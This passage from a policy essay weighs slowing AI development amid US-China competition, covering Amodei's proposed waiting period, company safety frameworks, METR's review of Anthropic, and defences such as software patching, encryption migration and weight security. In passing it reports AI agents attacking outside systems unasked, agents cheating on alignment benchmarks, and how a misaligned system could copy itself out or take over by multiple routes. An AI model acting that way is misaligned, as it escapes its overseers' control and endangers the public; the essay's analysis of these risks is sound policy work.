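The total delay is the same whatever pace the leader chooses. With an eight-month lead, the United States could stop for eight months or go at half speed for 16, and either way it would gain eight months for safety work before China caught up.

But American restraint would probably slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and research. If a share *c* of the American slowdown carried over to China, the lead would shrink more slowly and the total delay would be *L*/(1 − *c*). The right-hand column shows what would happen if strict chip controls doubled the lead.

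| Share of the slowdown that reaches China | Delay with an 8-month lead | Delay with a 16-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 16 months |
| One-third | 12 months | 24 months |
| Two-thirds | 24 months | 48 months |

Nobody has measured this share, and it would fall as China caught up and had less to copy.

Whether such delays are long enough depends on how hard alignment is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The United States might manage that alone under the more favourable assumptions in the table. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The race objection is therefore a good argument against relying on a decade-long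 unilateral slowdown, but it is a poor reason to reject one of several months.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. But six months of failed talks could use up most of an eight-month lead, leaving little time for slower development afterward. The country would still have gained six months of safety research.

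### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes using part of the lead to slow down. He changed his mind about this for two reasons: AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In September he feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

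He set out a plan with three parts. Companies would admit outside evaluators, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this with an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and evaluators inside the company would check that its safeguards worked as described. The government could block training as well as release.

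His most original proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. This targets the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model predicts for the waiting period and for two steps that Anthropic is taking alone.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
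|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. By the same model's estimate, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The postponement also let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines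 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, which suggests how long a company thinks it can wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Anthropic's wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Lifland is less critical and considers the experiment useful practice.

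The two also disagree about what a regulator should limit. In September Amodei suggested either capping the compute companies use to improve AI or blocking models that reach dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he now prefers blocking models because that rewards companies for making them safer. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can check how much compute a company uses, but judging whether a safeguard is adequate requires a science of risk assessment that is still immature.

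Amodei's plan assumes that the American lead is worth protecting and long enough that the US can give up some of it. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China. Lifland infers from the second essay that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, although Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

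By Lifland's figures, an eight-month lead could cover the 60-to-90-day wait. If China kept its present pace and did not steal the American models, about three to four and a half months of that lead would remain when AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei would also let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially, but a much longer wait would soon require China to slow down too.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments could start developing these tools before they agreed on whether or when to use them to slow down. Much of the work on monitoring chips and testing models would be useful for domestic rules even if the international effort failed.

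### The case for a national project

Other people who fear China's progress want the American government to take charge of AI development and win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moments. Under his plan, the government would use superintelligence to secure a decisive advantage and could then set the terms for everyone else.

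A national project could end the race between American companies. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the idea, accept that it would make safeguards easier to impose and keep dangerous models in fewer hands. But they list seven difficult things it must do, including avoiding war and preventing officials from using its AI to seize power. If each independently had a 90% chance of success, the project would have about a 48% chance of achieving all seven (0.9⁷). The same calculation gave 43% for the eight conditions of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, so acting alone does not make the task much simpler.

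The project could also leave the world worse off if it failed. It might provoke China into racing faster or attacking American data centres, and it would put the most powerful AI systems under one government, perhaps in secret, with few outsiders able to object. The government also seems unlikely to use its lead to work on safety. A president who had told the public that losing to China would be a disaster would find it hard to justify a six-month delay. Barnett and Scher therefore want researchers to work out in advance how the people running a national project could tell that it had become too dangerous.

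### What companies promise

Under a safety framework, a company defines dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has such an ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include firm commitments to stop if the safeguards are missing, and specify who decides.

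These frameworks need no government, but competition can weaken them. Anthropic has said it may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer passes a threshold without them. A reasonable argument for this exception is that a careful company that stopped alone would lose customers, income and influence, and the dangerous ability would exist anyway. But if every company made the same exception, the least careful developer could allow all the others to lower their safeguards.

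Individual companies also have too little reason to be careful. A company that delays bears the full loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know exactly how much was needed, even though they understood the stakes. AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows which model will be the first to cause a catastrophe.

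*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* suggests a public register in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file their planned responses to specific emergencies. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised. A public authority would have to run the register and collect any forfeited bonds.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. When Anthropic recruits someone because of a safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says that after this happens a few times, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, but other companies did agree to outside auditors within weeks of Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, and OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable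 models in September.

Companies would find it easier to slow down together than alone, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination would be legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, but Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce them.

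Without an agreement, a company can delay only by as much as its lead over competitors, which Greenblatt puts at two to nine months. It could use this time to repair its security, test its strongest model more thoroughly and have that model work on alignment instead of on its successor. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would set a company back two to four weeks, so any company in Greenblatt's range would still be ahead. The 60-to-90-day wait would set it back two to five months, so a company with a two-month lead would have none left by the time AI research was fully automated.

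### How well do company safeguards work?

The best outside evidence about one company's safeguards is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

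METR found Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that protection weakens with each more capable model. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. A lead of a few months therefore helps most if the company uses it early, before it has to rely on safeguards that METR couldn't vouch for.

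The review also shows why access matters, because only someone who had seen the withheld examples could know that the public evidence was too favourable. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Unless the law requires it, a company can withdraw access when the findings become embarrassing, which may be when outsiders need it most.

### Why promises need courts

Domestic plans rely on the rule of law at home instead of treaties. An audit means little if a company can mislead the auditor without penalty. Here too, informants need protection from domestic courts and an official willing to act on their reports. Liability, which Amodei wants to keep even for companies that follow safety rules, deters carelessness only if victims can sue and collect. It is least effective against the worst disasters, because no company can pay for damage far greater than its own value.

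Courts also have to restrain the government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

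The government argues, with good reason, that a military can't depend on a supplier that might change how a weapon or an intelligence system behaves during a war, and that elected officials have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how the armed forces use AI. But it could have bought models from another company without labelling Anthropic a risk.

The rulings concern different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But many safety plans require a developer to be able to correct a model, restrict its uses or switch it off, and the appeals court treated that kind of influence as a reason for the government to distrust the supplier.

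Anthropic could sue, one court ruled against the government, and the judges in the other disagreed openly, so the rule of law has not collapsed here. But a company can win under one law and remain under a damaging designation through another. Other companies considering a limit on military use now know that they could lose government business and spend months in court over it, and they may decide not to propose one.

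## Which protections work whatever other states do?

Some protections help whoever adopts them, even if every other government is racing to build more powerful AI. For example, a hospital can secure its software without any foreign government's agreement, and this makes it harder to hack wherever the attacker lives. Most of these measures rely on something from abroad, such as imported equipment or a shared technical standard, but they would remain almost as effective if a treaty collapsed. They work best against misuse and accidents, and least well against a misaligned system far more capable than the defenders' own AI.

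### Fixing software before attackers reach it

In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release because of its hacking ability, to about 50 organisations that build and maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own code, and within about a month they found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older model.

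Fixing the flaws was much harder than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 and confirmed 62% as serious, which suggests a total of nearly 3,900. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

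Many of those reports were only weeks old, so 75 understates what the project could achieve. Later progress is hard to judge. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and found that the entries did not add up to the 421 fixes claimed. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, but this means outsiders have to trust its totals.

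Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* says Anthropic is contributing up to $100 million in credits for using the model and about $4 million for open-source security. If the shortage is of people to write and test fixes, too much of the contribution seems to be in credits, though some of them may pay for AI-written fixes. Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

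Any company can repair its own software, and any government can pay the volunteers whose code its hospitals use. These repairs protect users everywhere, including in rival countries. Access to the strongest models is less evenly spread. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants after work with the US government, and the Cloud Security Alliance counts more than 15 countries among them. Everyone else depends on published patches, which also show attackers where the flaws were, so an organisation that is slow to install them may be in more danger for a while.

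### Replacing vulnerable encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret over an open network. It protects bank payments, software updates and much else, and relies on mathematical problems too hard to solve in practice. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards from the US agency NIST, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. Experts quoted two days earlier in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

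The switch had already begun because of quantum computers. A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) gives American agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and another year to change their digital signatures. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency suggests using larger versions of existing algorithms as a stopgap. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switches in the first half of 2027.

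The White House budget office (OMB) estimated in its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) that switching priority federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or well under $1 billion a year. The estimate excludes national security systems.

A government can order its own agencies to switch, but OMB warns that if the sender has switched and the receiver hasn't, they can't establish an encrypted link, and many systems will then refuse to send anything. Large technology companies can ease this problem because they supply the software at both ends of many connections. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch.

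Encryption therefore relies on shared standards more than most defences do, and those standards are splitting. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists Australia, Belgium and Canada as following NIST's algorithms, while China is choosing its own. The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* was published in March 2026, so the Chinese standards may not arrive until 2029. Banks and manufacturers that deal with both blocs might have to support two systems. But each bloc could still protect itself, and if one set of algorithms were broken, the other might still be secure.

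New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI codebreaking could not have come at a better time, because the world is changing its algorithms anyway. He makes an exception for a future in which AI can solve all the hard problems that encryption could be based on. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than trusting any one of them. But replacing an algorithm does not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

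### Making a pandemic harder to start and easier to survive

AI may help more people design a dangerous pathogen, but they would still need to make it, and it would need to spread. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check each order against known dangerous sequences. The software is cheap, and some of it is free. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, and that a software update then caught most. Screening also fails if a buyer can use a careless supplier or a benchtop DNA-making machine.

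The effectiveness of protective equipment depends less on how cleverly a pathogen was designed. A well-fitted respirator filters an airborne virus whether it came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI system. If reusable respirators cost $40 each, a government could equip 20 million essential workers for $800 million. It would have to buy them before a pandemic, because other governments may restrict exports once one begins, as dozens did with masks and other medical supplies in early 2020.

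| Measure | What one country can do alone | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Require it of domestic suppliers and of publicly funded buyers | Screening by foreign suppliers, and shared lists of dangerous sequences |
| Pathogen monitoring | Test sewage, hospital patients and arriving travellers | Early reports from the country where an outbreak starts |
| Protective equipment | Stockpile respirators and clean indoor air | Imported materials, unless it stocks up before a crisis |

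### Keeping model weights from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets the model without paying to train it. Protecting weights matters more when treaties fail, because a lead over a rival is useful only if the rival can't steal it. If an American company with an eight-month lead paused to make its newest model safe and Chinese spies copied that model, the company would lose most of its lead. The same protection makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

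One safeguard is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the data centre releases at most one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights over the network would take 1,000 days. This could work for a model that a company uses only for research, but a model with hundreds of millions of customers has to send out far more data.

In 2024 researchers at RAND described five levels of security for model weights, from stopping amateurs to withstanding a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought companies would need government help to reach the highest level. The standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 for its strongest models did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security problems, which is progress but also shows how much routine work remained.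 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security again after the encryption findings, but did not say which attackers they could now keep out. Current security practices still seem unable to stop a determined state.

A government can require better security without other states' agreement, although it would still have to trust imported hardware. The main drawback is probably slower research, since staff can't move models and data around freely. That gives a company in a close race a reason to do less about security than it should.

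Even if a company protected its model's weights perfectly, rivals could still copy the model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Companies can detect and block some of these accounts, but they still have to show their models' answers to paying customers.

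### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the clearest test of a defence that must work without cooperation, because nobody can recall them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The comparison comes from a competitor, but NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

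If the comparison is right, Project Glasswing gave its members a head start of about five months over anyone who could download a comparable model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an August letter in which more than 100 companies said organisations had only months to prepare. That warning was hardly exaggerated. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Attackers in any country can use such a tool, so its origin is weak evidence of who was responsible.

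The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, are at least as worried about American companies depending on Chinese models. They compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that a model is harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight alternatives.

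A ban could keep hidden flaws out of American systems, but it would not stop an attacker who already has the model. Releasing a strong American open-weight model would add another model that nobody could recall. Patched software and stockpiled respirators help protect against attacks that use either country's models.

### Safety methods that rivals can copy

Published alignment research is close to what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of a method doesn't prevent others from using it. Rivals can adopt the method without agreements, inspections or any contact with each other.

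Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how few resources such methods could come to need. They had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery of users and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, five agents ran in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and compare results with the other agents. Separate software scored each method on several tests and rejected any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. A further test, hidden from the agents, checked whether the improvement carried over.

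The agents reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on larger models. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. This comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full run cost at most

5 × 48 × $4 = $960,

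plus the rented chips. Chen and colleagues published their code and also improved two Chinese open models, so nothing obvious would stop a Chinese developer from using the approach.

The agents could improve only what the tests measured. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which matters because developers do a lot of it. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, so a developer wrongly concludes that its next model is safe. Other developers would adopt a cheap, published method with such an error as easily as a sound one.

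Rival developers are likely to adopt safety methods readily when they also improve the product, since customers don't want an assistant that invents facts or obeys a stranger's hidden instructions. Competition is more likely to discourage a method that delays a release, uses scarce chips or makes a model less capable. It can also discourage a method with none of these drawbacks if customers like the fault it corrects, as many people like flattery. Because reliable models sell, a developer may keep its best method secret. Still, rivals sometimes cooperate voluntarily. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's public models for misalignment.

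### Could these defences contain a superintelligence?

A misaligned system far more capable than the defenders' own might find software flaws the defenders had missed, design a pathogen their sensors didn't recognise, or persuade somebody to let it in. Published safety methods would not help if the system's developer ignored them, or if the methods stopped working at that level of ability.

The strongest reply came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who objected in 2025 that the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027* lets the leading AI become enormously more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can transform medicine and industry, other people's AI should also be able to detect new diseases and secure computers. Software is the most promising case. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before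 They Go Rogue* cites Mozilla's argument that AI could eventually end the era of "zero-days", flaws that attackers discover before the software's makers do. Even imperfect defences could be worthwhile if they made an attempted takeover slow and visible enough for others to respond.

A takeover's chance of success depends heavily on whether it would require many steps or could happen by many routes. If it needed five steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, it would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it could happen by any of five separate routes, and defenders had an 80% chance of blocking each, it would succeed about 67% of the time, because defenders would block all five only 33% of the time. A very capable system would probably be good at finding new routes.

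Buterin's reply is convincing if AI improves over years and several developers stay close in capability, because defenders would then have systems nearly as good as the attacker's and time to use them. It is much weaker if one project goes through an intelligence explosion in a few weeks. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos found, and building a respirator factory takes far longer.
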